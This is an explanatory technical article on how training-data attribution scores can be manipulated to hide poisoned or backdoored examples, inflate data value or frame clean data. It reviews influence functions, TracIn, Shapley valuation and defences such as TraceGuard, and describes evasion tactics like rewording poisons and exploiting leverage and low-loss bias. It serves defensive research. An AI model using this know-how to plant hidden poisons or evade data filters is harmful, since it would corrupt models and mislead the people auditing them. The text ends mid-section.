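# Manipulating training-data attribution scores to hide poisons, inflate value or frame benign data

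## What attribution scores measure and who might want to change them

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Given a trained model and one output of interest, such as the probability that a spam filter gives to "spam" for a particular email, a method assigns each training example a real number for its importance to that output, called its attribution score. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the task in roughly these terms. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or malicious data, and a growing body of work proposes paying data suppliers according to them. Both uses give some people a reason to tamper with the scores.

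### The leave-out effect

"Importance" is vague, and nobody can call a score right or wrong until the word has a precise meaning. The usual meaning is counterfactual. Train the model on all $n$ examples and record its loss (a number that grows as its answers get worse) on a test input. Then remove one example $z$, train again from scratch and record the loss again. The difference is the leave-out effect:

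$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters learned from the full training set and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ those learned without $z$. A positive value means the model does worse on the test input when trained without $z$. The same definition applies to a set of examples, though the effect of removing the set need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each example individually.

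Retraining without each example in turn is impractical at any realistic scale. A set of 50,000 images would need 50,000 further training runs, which Koh and Liang (2017) call prohibitive in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Some methods train on random subsets and fit scores to the results, but according to Park and colleagues these still need thousands or tens of thousands of trained models. The results are also noisy, because two runs on identical data with different random seeds give different models, and the effect of one example among 50,000 can easily be smaller than that difference. So most scores used in practice estimate the leave-out effect, or something related to it, without retraining.

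### Scores from gradients

Koh and Liang took their estimate from statistics, where researchers had developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for small regression problems. The trick is to ask a smaller question. Give $z$ a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of extra weight in the training loss and work out how the best parameters shift. At the original minimum the average gradient is zero. With the extra term, the minimum moves by some $\Delta$, and to first order the new gradient vanishes when $\varepsilon \nabla L(z) + H\Delta = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Hence $\Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a predicted change in the test loss:

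$$\text{score}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function. (Koh and Liang write it with the opposite sign and without the $1/n$; here it is positive when removing $z$ would raise the test loss.) The right-hand factor is the push that $z$ exerts on the parameters, and the left-hand factor is the sensitivity of the test loss to such a push. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. If they hardly constrain them in some direction, a push that way moves the model further and raises the score. Koh and Liang also point out that, in logistic regression, examples with a high training loss have larger gradients and therefore more influence, so outliers can dominate. An attacker can exploit both properties.

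The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss. Deep networks do not have convex losses, and developers seldom train them to a precise minimum. Koh and Liang tested how well the predictions hold up when these assumptions fail. For a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the real ones across the 500 most influential examples for a misclassified image. For a convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation across the 100 most influential examples was still 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Park and colleagues later tested estimators of this type on standard vision and language networks, measuring how well the scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, and found them much weaker.

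The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. With $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Practitioners therefore approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once for each test input, then take its dot product with every training gradient.

A cruder method omits the Hessian and uses only the gradient dot product, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$. A positive value means that a small training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on the test input. Using this method means assuming that one such step, taken at the final parameters, approximates the full effect of training on $z$.

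TracIn weakens that assumption by adding up dot products over the course of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin from an ideal version: each time the training process uses $z$, note how far the loss on the test input falls, and sum these falls. If training handles one example at a time, the sums for all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss between the start and the end of training. Since replaying a whole run is impractical, the working version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_k}$ with step sizes $\eta_i$:

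$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t_i})$$

The formula requires small steps, a constant step size between checkpoints and one visit to each example between consecutive checkpoints. It does not require convergence. The first-order approximation seems sound, since Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 on MNIST between the estimated and actual change in loss at each step. The other simplifications are harder to defend. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the ideal version's single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

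TracIn and the influence function also measure different things. TracIn describes what happened in the actual training run, whereas the influence function estimates what would happen in a run without $z$. Garima and colleagues give the case of a training set with two copies of an influential example, where deleting either copy may change nothing because the other remains. A more accurate estimate of the leave-out effect will still show this masking, because the masking is part of the effect itself.

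TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, approximates the network with a simpler model built on randomly projected gradients. It then applies an existing leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to that model.

### The Shapley value for data

Markets for data have mostly looked elsewhere, to game theory. Suppose that $N$ people contribute data and that $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the data of a subset $S$, for example its accuracy on a test set. Let the contributors arrive in random order and credit each with the improvement on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all $N!$ orders. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, write it as

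$$s_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[\, U(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi}) \,\right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of contributors who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Take two people with identical data, either of whom lifts a model's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Their leave-out effects are both zero. Their Shapley values are 20 points each, since each of them comes first in half the orders.

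The Shapley value is attractive partly because, as Jia and colleagues point out, it is the only rule that divides the whole value among the contributors, treats equal contributions equally, gives nothing to data that never help and stays consistent when a buyer adds several tasks together. It also has some empirical support. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) looked for wrong labels by inspecting training examples, starting with the least valuable. Ranking examples by Shapley value exposed the bad labels early in all three models, while ranking them by leave-one-out score did about as well as random inspection in two.

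Exact computation requires the performance of every possible subset, so the work grows exponentially with $N$, and each evaluation normally requires training a model. A standard sampling method still takes on the order of $N^2 \log N$ trainings. Some approximations need less computation, including one that uses influence functions. With any of these methods, the scheme assumes that a single number captures what the buyer wants and that the list of contributors is fixed before the valuation starts. A seller who can invent contributors could exploit the second assumption, which *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) identifies as common in earlier work.

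### What people do with the scores

Koh and Liang used attribution to debug a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They trained it on 20,000 patients after removing 20 children from the data, which left four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Looking at the learned coefficients did not help, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature for being a child. The influence scores did help, because for one wrongly classified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples.

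Security researchers use the same procedure to detect sabotage. A poison is a training example that an attacker inserts or alters to make the model misbehave, and the target is the test input, or class of inputs, on which the attacker wants it to misbehave. A backdoor poison ties the misbehaviour to a trigger, such as a pixel set to its maximum value. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, score every training example against the model's actual prediction, whether or not it was correct, so a high score means that the example pushed the model towards that prediction. They treat a test input as a likely target if it has an unusual number of very influential training examples, and then delete those examples. They reason that an attacker who controls perhaps 1% of the data must make those few examples highly influential.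 In some experiments they found every poison without removing any clean data. An attacker facing this defence wants the poison to score low. If that isn't possible, raising the scores of clean examples may work instead, because the defender will then delete clean data or give up on the method.

In a data market, a high score earns the provider money instead of getting the data deleted. Jia and colleagues were building a system with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients submit parts of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them, but how to split the payment was an open question. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, consider a developer who pays the providers of the top-ranked examples. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, imagine a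 consortium of hospitals that reimburses each site by its contribution, and a marketplace that drops suppliers whose scores fall below a threshold. These are mostly plans and scenarios, so the sums at stake today are hard to judge. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes an attribution method, warns that scores alone do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

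### Error without an attacker

Attribution scores can be wrong even when nobody manipulates them. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as examples or more, even in logistic regression. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes rankings that change substantially after adding noise or removing a few examples. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the results of actually reweighting or filtering the data. *DATE-LM* (2025), an attribution benchmark, found that no method was best on every task and that a simple baseline without attribution was good enough on some.

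None of this is manipulation, which requires someone to change something in order to move a score. If a method gives a poison a low score, the attacker may have hidden it, or the method may be poor at finding poisons of that kind. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that many gradient-based estimators have the second problem. They rank examples that the model has learned confidently as unimportant, because such examples have small losses and hence small gradients. To show that an attacker hid a poison, one has to run the same estimator on a comparable poison that nobody optimised to evade it.

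The line between estimator error and manipulation blurs once an attacker learns about the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple class of poisons that would evade detection by influence functions but that their corrected version would catch. A better estimator may do nothing against inflation, however. If a seller turns ordinary images into outliers and the model comes to depend on them, their high scores may accurately estimate the effect of leaving them out, but the buyer has still paid extra for data that are no more useful than before.

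### Threat models

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Three goals matter here. Hiding means lowering a poison's score without removing its harmful effect. Inflation means raising the score of one's own data above what the data's usefulness warrants. Framing means getting innocent examples scored, or treated, as harmful.

The formulas above indicate where an attacker can intervene. Changing the content of a training example changes its gradient. Changing the test input changes the test gradient, and with it the scores of all the training examples at once. Somebody who controls the model can alter every factor in the influence function, a possibility that *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) takes up. The Shapley value has further weak points in its list of players and its measured utilities. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes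 a copier attack, in which a seller duplicates existing data, and a shell-company attack, in which a provider splits its data among several nominal firms. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025), the cheat keeps one identity and submits altered data when the valuer retrains on subsets. (In federated learning several clients train a shared model while each keeps its raw data at home.)

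Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary widely. For hiding poisons, Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately favour the attacker, who may know the clean data and the training settings but not the random seed. Wang and colleagues assume a seller who cannot see the training set, the validation set, the model's parameters or the scores, and who must rely on what carries over from one round of data collection to the next. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulate a memorization score, a type of influence estimate, using only the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues let their client see the shared model in each round but not the other clients' updates. However, their algorithm takes its reference direction from a set of honest updates, which seems inconsistent with that restriction.

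| Goal | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Content of the poisons | Any pre-trained starting parameters and, where applicable, the training settings and clean data (Hammoudeh and Lowd) |
| Inflate | Content of its own examples, through small changes to real data | Either the data distribution and training algorithm, or the outputs of the previous round's model (Wang and colleagues) |
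| Inflate | Content of its own examples | The model's outputs (Do and colleagues) |
| Inflate | Synthetic examples in its share of a joint training run | The shared model in each round and the general type of attribution rule (Gao and colleagues) |
| Inflate | Number of identities | That the buyer values each named group as one player (*Faithful Group Shapley Value*) |
| Inflate | Reported values, through the data it submits for valuation | The valuation rule and the performance of the full model (*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*) |
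| Frame | Content of its own examples | Which innocent data should take the blame, and how the defender acts on scores |
| Any of the three | The model | The model itself, since the attacker trains or supplies it (*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*) |
| Hide or frame | The test input | Enough about the model to estimate its gradients |

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass, and attacks that ignore the defence are a weak test of it. The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. Someone inflating a score can succeed with useless data, provided the buyer does not notice. Hiding a poison can be harder, because the attacker has to lower its score while still making the model misbehave on the target, and these two demands conflict if the score tracks the example's effect.

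## The argument that a working poison cannot hide its influence

Researchers who search for poisons with attribution scores usually argue that the poisons must be unusually influential, because the attacker controls only a small part of the training data and the attack works only if that part changes what the model does. A method that measures influence should therefore find them. Hammoudeh and Lowd make this argument, as do Thota and Nilizadeh in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defence for models that summarise text. The poisons they study teach a false link, such as one between a favourable document and a hostile summary, and they expect that learning such a link takes large parameter updates.

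The argument combines five claims:

1. A successful set of poisons has a large joint effect on the target.
2. A large joint effect shows up in the effects of the individual poisons.
3. The attribution score tracks those individual effects.
4. Clean examples score lower than the poisons.
5. The defender computes the scores for the right target.

The first is close to true by definition. The other four are empirical, and a poison can escape if any one of them fails.

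### How large the joint effect has to be

An attack succeeds when the model misbehaves on the target and would not have done so without the poisons. Removing the whole set of poisons would therefore undo the attack, so the set has a leave-out effect. That effect only has to be large enough to change the prediction, and how large that is depends on the target.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measure this with a "poisoning distance". They take a clean model with parameters $w_c$, compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the target $x_t$ as if the attacker's label $y_p$ were correct, and look for the smallest single step that makes the model give that label:

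$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

Some targets lie so near a decision boundary that a small step is enough to change how they are classified. Xu and colleagues took 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data and ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The success rate averaged 78.94% but varied widely, with 58.67% of the attacks working every time and 17.44% working less than 40% of the time. Pictures that clean models had classified inconsistently during training were the easiest targets.

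An attacker who is free to choose which input to target can pick an easy one and use fewer or weaker poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that their defence may miss such an attack, because it looks for several influential examples at once. An attacker who needs to fool the model on one particular, difficult input is less able to reduce the poisons in this way.

### From the set to its members

If effects added up, $m$ poisons with a joint effect $\Delta$ would contribute $\Delta/m$ each on average, and at least one would contribute at least that much. An attacker could shrink each share by using more poisons, but only up to the number available.

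However, the effects of individual poisons often don't sum to their combined effect, because similar poisons can mask one another. If an attacker inserts 100 poisons when any ten would be enough, each poison has a leave-out effect near zero, although together they cause the whole attack.

An experiment in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such redundancy can go. The paper tests a filter for poisoned image-and-text data on an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, which succeeded 81.16% of the time against an undefended model. The filter found about nine in ten of the poisons. Deleting only those lowered the success rate to 78.98%, whereas deleting all the poisons lowered it to 1.55%. The poisons the filter found therefore had a combined leave-out effect of about two percentage points, because the few that remained could sustain the attack. Each condition was trained only once,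 but a gap of 77 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other attacks fail after losing a smaller share of their poisons. When Hammoudeh and Lowd defended an image classifier against a poisoning attack, deleting 65.1% of the poisons on average was enough to correct the prediction on the target.

Redundancy may affect gradient-based scores less, since they don't measure the leave-out effect exactly. At fixed parameters, the dot product between a poison's gradient and the target's gradient is the same whether or not the training set contains a copy of the poison. But training on similar poisons helps the model fit each of them, so their losses fall and their gradients shrink, which can still lower their scores.

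### From the effect to the score

A poison may have a large effect of its own and still get a low score because the estimator is inaccurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd constructed a case in which 150 inserted images determined the model's behaviour on similar images, yet none of the standard estimators they tried consistently ranked those 150 at the top. An attacker can exploit such errors with poisons like those Rubinstein and Hopkins describe, or optimise the poisons directly for a low score.

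Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that poisons must align with the target at some point during training to change the prediction, and that a score summed over checkpoints can detect this alignment even if the attacker has crafted the poisons so that their gradients look harmless once training has finished. The attacker also doesn't know the random seed, so the poisons have to work on average over many possible runs, which presumably makes it hard to time their effect to fall between checkpoints.

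This argument seems right for poisons that act on the target directly, but it is less convincing for poisons that work through other examples. If the poisons alter the features that the network learns early on, and clean examples then cause it to misclassify the target, the dot products will attribute much of the error to the clean examples.

### Rare but legitimate examples

A defender who deletes the top-ranked examples needs poisons to score high and clean examples to score low. The argument so far supports only the first condition.

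In ordinary data the assumption often holds, because most predictions rest on many examples that each contribute a little. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that unattacked test inputs mostly had many weak influences and few very strong ones. But the assumption can fail for rare cases. Hammoudeh and Lowd count it as a strength of deep networks that they can learn a rare case from one or two examples, and those few examples are highly influential without being poisoned. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data were like this, and a rule that deleted examples with extreme scores would have removed everything the model had learned about children.

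Hammoudeh and Lowd delete examples only after identifying a suspected target, so an unusual example that helps the model elsewhere is safe. Whether their procedure would have spared the four children depends on how many high scores the defender requires before suspecting a test input. In their main experiments, the procedure removed at most 0.73% of the clean data. This is encouraging, but those tasks had a few classes with many examples each, so they are weaker evidence about data with small minorities.

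Thota and Nilizadeh select the most influential examples, then check each one for signs of an attack, such as a summary that reverses the document's sentiment or contradicts its facts. This check should keep many legitimate outliers from being mistaken for poisons, but it requires guessing what the attacker wants, which influence scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

Besides raising the scores of clean examples, an attacker can insert so many poisons that high scores stop being unusual. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to have trouble when poisons make up roughly 10% of the data, though they point out that such an attacker would be hard to stop anyway.

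### Finding the right target

An attribution score is always computed for a particular test input or set of inputs. Suppose a retailer poisons a spam filter so that it blocks a competitor's emails. If the defender computes scores for an unrelated email, the poisons may score close to zero, and those scores will be correct. Backdoor poisons may likewise have little effect on inputs that lack the trigger. In these cases, the attacker doesn't need to make the estimator produce wrong scores if the defender computes them for the wrong input.

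Averaging over many inputs helps only if the attack affects many of them. Thota and Nilizadeh average each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. That suits their problem because their attacker uses no trigger and wants to distort summaries in general. If an attack changed the output on only one of the 1,000 documents, averaging would divide that document's contribution by 1,000.

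They also suggest that defenders without trusted documents could assemble some by treating the training examples with the lowest influence as probably clean. This is circular if an attacker has managed to lower a poison's score, because the hidden poison would become part of the reference set.

Hammoudeh and Lowd search for the target instead. For each suspect test input, they score every training example's influence on it, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that is robust to outliers. They then compare the $\kappa$-th largest result with the same value for other test inputs. If it is unusually high, at least $\kappa$ training examples have an exceptional influence on this input, and it is a likely target. An attack with fewer than $\kappa$ poisons is much harder to detect.

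In their tests, the search found the targets of two backdoor attacks and one text-poisoning attack almost perfectly. In an image-poisoning attack with a single target, it ranked the right input first about three times out of four. One target can be enough to expose a backdoor that affects many inputs. In a speech-recognition attack, cleaning the training data using a single target cut the attack's success rate across all targets from 100% to 4.7%.

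This depends on the defender examining a target input. For a backdoor, somebody must have caught an input containing the trigger. For a poison aimed at one person's photograph, the defender must think to check that photograph.

### TraceGuard

The newest defence built on the argument is TraceGuard (September 2026), which Li and colleagues designed to filter image-text datasets before training. At that stage the defender has no trained model, gradients or known target, and so cannot compute attribution scores. They aimed to keep the first claim, about the joint effect, without relying on individual scores.

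Li and colleagues let $J$ measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour that the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the poisons raise $J$ by at least some positive amount $\kappa$ (a different quantity from Hammoudeh and Lowd's $\kappa$). They write the increase as

$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} I(z)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and $z$ is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger phrase or a false association between two concepts. $I(z)$ combines how common the pattern is among the poisons with their average first-order contribution to the attack. The remainder $R$ covers everything else, including interactions between examples and the error of the approximation. If $|R| < \kappa$, so that the remainder alone cannot make the attack succeed, it follows that

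$$\max_{z} I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|} > 0$$

because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. At least one shared pattern must therefore push the model towards the attacker's goal, and the smaller the poisoned fraction, the harder it must push.

This version of the argument is more careful because it makes claims only about groups of poisons. It still has two weaknesses. Nobody has shown that $R$ is small for a deep network, where interactions may dominate. The number of patterns, $|\mathcal{Z}|$, also appears in the denominator, so an attacker who spreads the attack over more patterns weakens the guarantee for each.

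The next step asks what makes a pattern's contribution large. In a linear layer, the gradient for an example is the product of the layer's input $h$ and the loss gradient at its output, $\delta$. The dot product of two examples' gradients therefore splits into two factors:

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle \, \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle$$

Poisons reinforce one another when they have similar internal representations and push the model's output in the same direction. The defender cannot observe either factor in the model that will eventually be trained, so Li and colleagues look for traces in the data instead, using CLIP, a public model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors.

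TraceGuard computes six features. Two test whether examples with similar images also have similar texts, and the reverse. A third compares the examples reached by going from image neighbours to text neighbours with those reached in the opposite order, and a fourth measures how much similarity is lost in crossing between image and text. The last two measure how often an example's most common phrase occurs in the whole collection, and how much better the text fits its neighbours once one phrase is removed. TraceGuard then ranks the examples on combinations of these features, looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

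The six features are symptoms that a shared influence might produce, not measures of influence, and Li and colleagues call their ability to separate poisons from clean data an empirical prediction. Rank correlations between the features and gradient-based influence estimates reached 0.76 for the BadCLIP attack but lay between −0.05 and 0.26 for the Text-Guided Backdoor. TraceGuard still found every poison in the second attack, so its success there is poor evidence that the features track individual influence. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for the link in another experiment, where they weakened five attacks while keeping the number of poisons fixed and found that the poisons stood out less on the features.

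Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The rival filter that found the most poisons removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean examples. For models trained on the filtered data, measured attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations. The exceptions include ToxicTextCLIP, where attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0% in the main comparison, and two attacks that barely worked before filtering.

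### Attacks on TraceGuard

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The attacker could vary the wording of the poisoned texts so that no phrase recurred too often, alter the images so that their neighbours looked consistent with the text, or do both. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Change to the poisons | Success without filter | Poisons removed | Success with filter |
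|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings, altered images | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Eight wordings | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

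The BadCLIP++ results are consistent with the argument. The attacker could get 99% of the poisons past the filter, but only with changes that had already ruined the attack. MP-Nav also became almost ineffective when the attacker altered the images. These results don't prove that hiding a poison must weaken it this much, since a better optimiser might have found poisons that stayed hidden and still worked.

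The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. Two alternative wordings were enough to hide most of the poisons, and with no filter in place, the reworded attack was on average no weaker than the original. The results vary too much between runs to conclude that rewording made the attack stronger (the 33.9% has a standard deviation of 18.9 points). The sharp drop in detection is much clearer. Because the filter kept removing examples while missing most of the poisons, it discarded 9.9% of the clean examples instead of 5.3%.

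TraceGuard can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Li and colleagues rebuilt the BadCLIP++ data with different proportions of poison, and at all four non-zero rates below 5% the filter found no poisons, although it discarded 10% of the data. Low rates cannot fully explain this, because the filter found every poison in the original test, where the removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Performance also depends on the choice of public model. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons with one version of CLIP and 1% of them with another.

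The most direct test of whether TraceGuard mistakes legitimate examples for poison is to run it on data without any poison. It removed between 5% and 10% of the examples from three such collections, and 20% from a mixture of four sources. It always removes something, because it falls back on a small set of top-ranked examples when no group stands out. But it removed far more than that minimum from the mixture, and it did so unevenly across the sources. It removed 5% of the examples in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, when it examined them alone, and 41.4% when they were part of the mixture.

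## How a score can miss a harmful example

An attacker may not need to alter a poison to get it past a filter, because some harmful poisons get low attribution scores anyway. An influence function understates the effect of an example that largely determines part of the model by itself. Gradient-based scores for an example shrink as the model learns it. When similar poisons mask one another, removing any one of them changes little, so even a perfect estimate of its leave-out effect is low. The argument that a working poison cannot avoid a high score holds only if these cases are rare.

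### Leverage

The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight, with the Hessian held fixed. But the example contributes to the Hessian, so removing it also loosens the constraints on the parameters. Least squares has a simple formula for the exact effect of removal, so the resulting error can be calculated.

Let $x_i$ be the features of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label, and choose $\hat\theta$ to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2$. The Hessian of this sum is $H = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. If $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ is the residual, the gradient of the example's own loss is $-x_i e_i$. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the example shifts the parameters by

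$$\Delta_{\text{IF}} = -H^{-1} x_i e_i$$

Without example $i$, the Hessian is $H - x_i x_i^\top$. The loss is quadratic, so a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation, lands exactly on the new solution:

$$\Delta_{\text{exact}} = -(H - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_i e_i$$

The only difference is which Hessian one inverts. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, gives

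$$\Delta_{\text{exact}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{IF}}}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the fitted model depends on this one example's position in feature space. The true effect is 1.1 times the predicted effect at a leverage of 0.1, 2 times at 0.5, and 10 times at 0.9.

Suppose a model trained on clean data would predict 0 for some input, and an attacker inserts that input with the label 10 and a leverage of 0.9. The new model predicts 9, leaving a residual of 1. Removing the poison would lower the prediction from 9 to 0, but the influence function predicts a drop of only 0.9. It underestimates the effect because it is proportional to the residual, which the poison has made small by pulling the fit toward its own label.

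In ordinary least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$, so their average over $n$ examples is $d/n$. With 512 parameters and 40,000 examples, the average is about 0.01 and the correction hardly matters. With only 1,600 examples, the average is 0.32, and an example with that leverage has about 1.5 times its predicted effect. An attacker can insert an example with far more leverage than average by giving it unusual features, since few other examples constrain the model in that direction.

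When leverage varies between examples, the influence function's error varies too, and this can mislead a defender who only ranks examples. An error that was the same for every example would not change the ranking. If a clean example has a predicted effect of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.1, and a poison has a predicted effect of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.9, the influence function ranks the clean example higher, but the true effects are 0.33 for the clean example and 1 for the poison.

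### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins generalize this correction as the rescaled influence function. For each example, they take a Newton step on the training loss with that example left out. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing the ordinary influence by $1-h_i$, where the formula for the leverage $h_i$ is slightly different in the logistic case. To estimate the effect of removing a set of examples, they add the rescaled influences of its members. A single Newton step for the whole set would be more accurate, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every set the defender tries. Rescaling added almost nothing to the running time in their experiments.

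They tested the method on logistic regression models for images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, chosen at random, in clusters of similar examples or by high influence, and retrained. The rescaled estimate was close to the actual change in nearly every case, while the ordinary influence function was typically too low. On one dataset of cat and dog photographs, the influence function even ranked the removed groups in the wrong order. The two estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, or when a strong penalty on large parameters kept leverage low.

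In one poisoning experiment, researchers used a model that distinguishes trucks from automobiles, with 9,600 training photographs and 2,048 features. For each poison, they picked a random test photograph, added it to the training set with the wrong label, such as an automobile labelled as a truck, and trained the model. They then estimated how the model's output for that photograph would change without the poison, and retrained the model without it to check. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled version came much closer. The experiment didn't measure where the poison would rank among the clean photographs, so it is only indirect evidence that a defender would find the poison.

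Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect rescaled influence functions to be a secure general defence against poisoning. They tested these functions only on logistic regression, and computing them still requires the inverse Hessian.

Rescaling also does little for a poison that the model fits mainly because the training set contains others like it. In least squares, an example's residual is $1-h_i$ times what it would be if the model had trained without that example, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. Dividing by $1-h_i$ undoes only the shrinkage that the example itself caused. Each of these similar poisons has low leverage and a small residual, so rescaling barely changes its score.

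### Low loss

Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting bias the low-loss penalty. The chain rule splits an example's gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $a$ is the model's raw output and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of that output. In logistic regression, the first factor is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, this factor has size 0.4. At 0.999, it has size 0.001. If the two examples have similar features, the confidently learned one gets a score about 400 times smaller. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for common losses with a single output, a lower loss always goes with a smaller first factor. With several classes, this is mostly true.

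An example whose gradient is small at the end may still have contributed a lot earlier in training. The small gradient means only that another small step on the example would change little. This helps attackers, because networks often learn poisons quickly and with high confidence. A trigger such as a coloured square is much easier to recognise than the difference between a dog and a bird.

The bias is at its worst in Hammoudeh and Lowd's case of the 150 inserted images. They trained a network to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs plus the inserted images, which were handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. Networks trained on the photographs alone classified handwritten digits more or less at random, but adding the zeros made them classify every test zero as an aeroplane. Yet the training losses on the zeros were generally several orders of magnitude lower than those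 on the photographs, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential training examples for the prediction on a test zero.

TracIn did better because it uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network hasn't yet learned the poisons. But during one pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. The version of TracIn that credits an example only when a batch contains it therefore gave very different scores to nearly interchangeable zeros. TracInCP, which scores every example at every checkpoint, was less sensitive to the order of the batches.

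### GAS

The remedy that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose is to divide each gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

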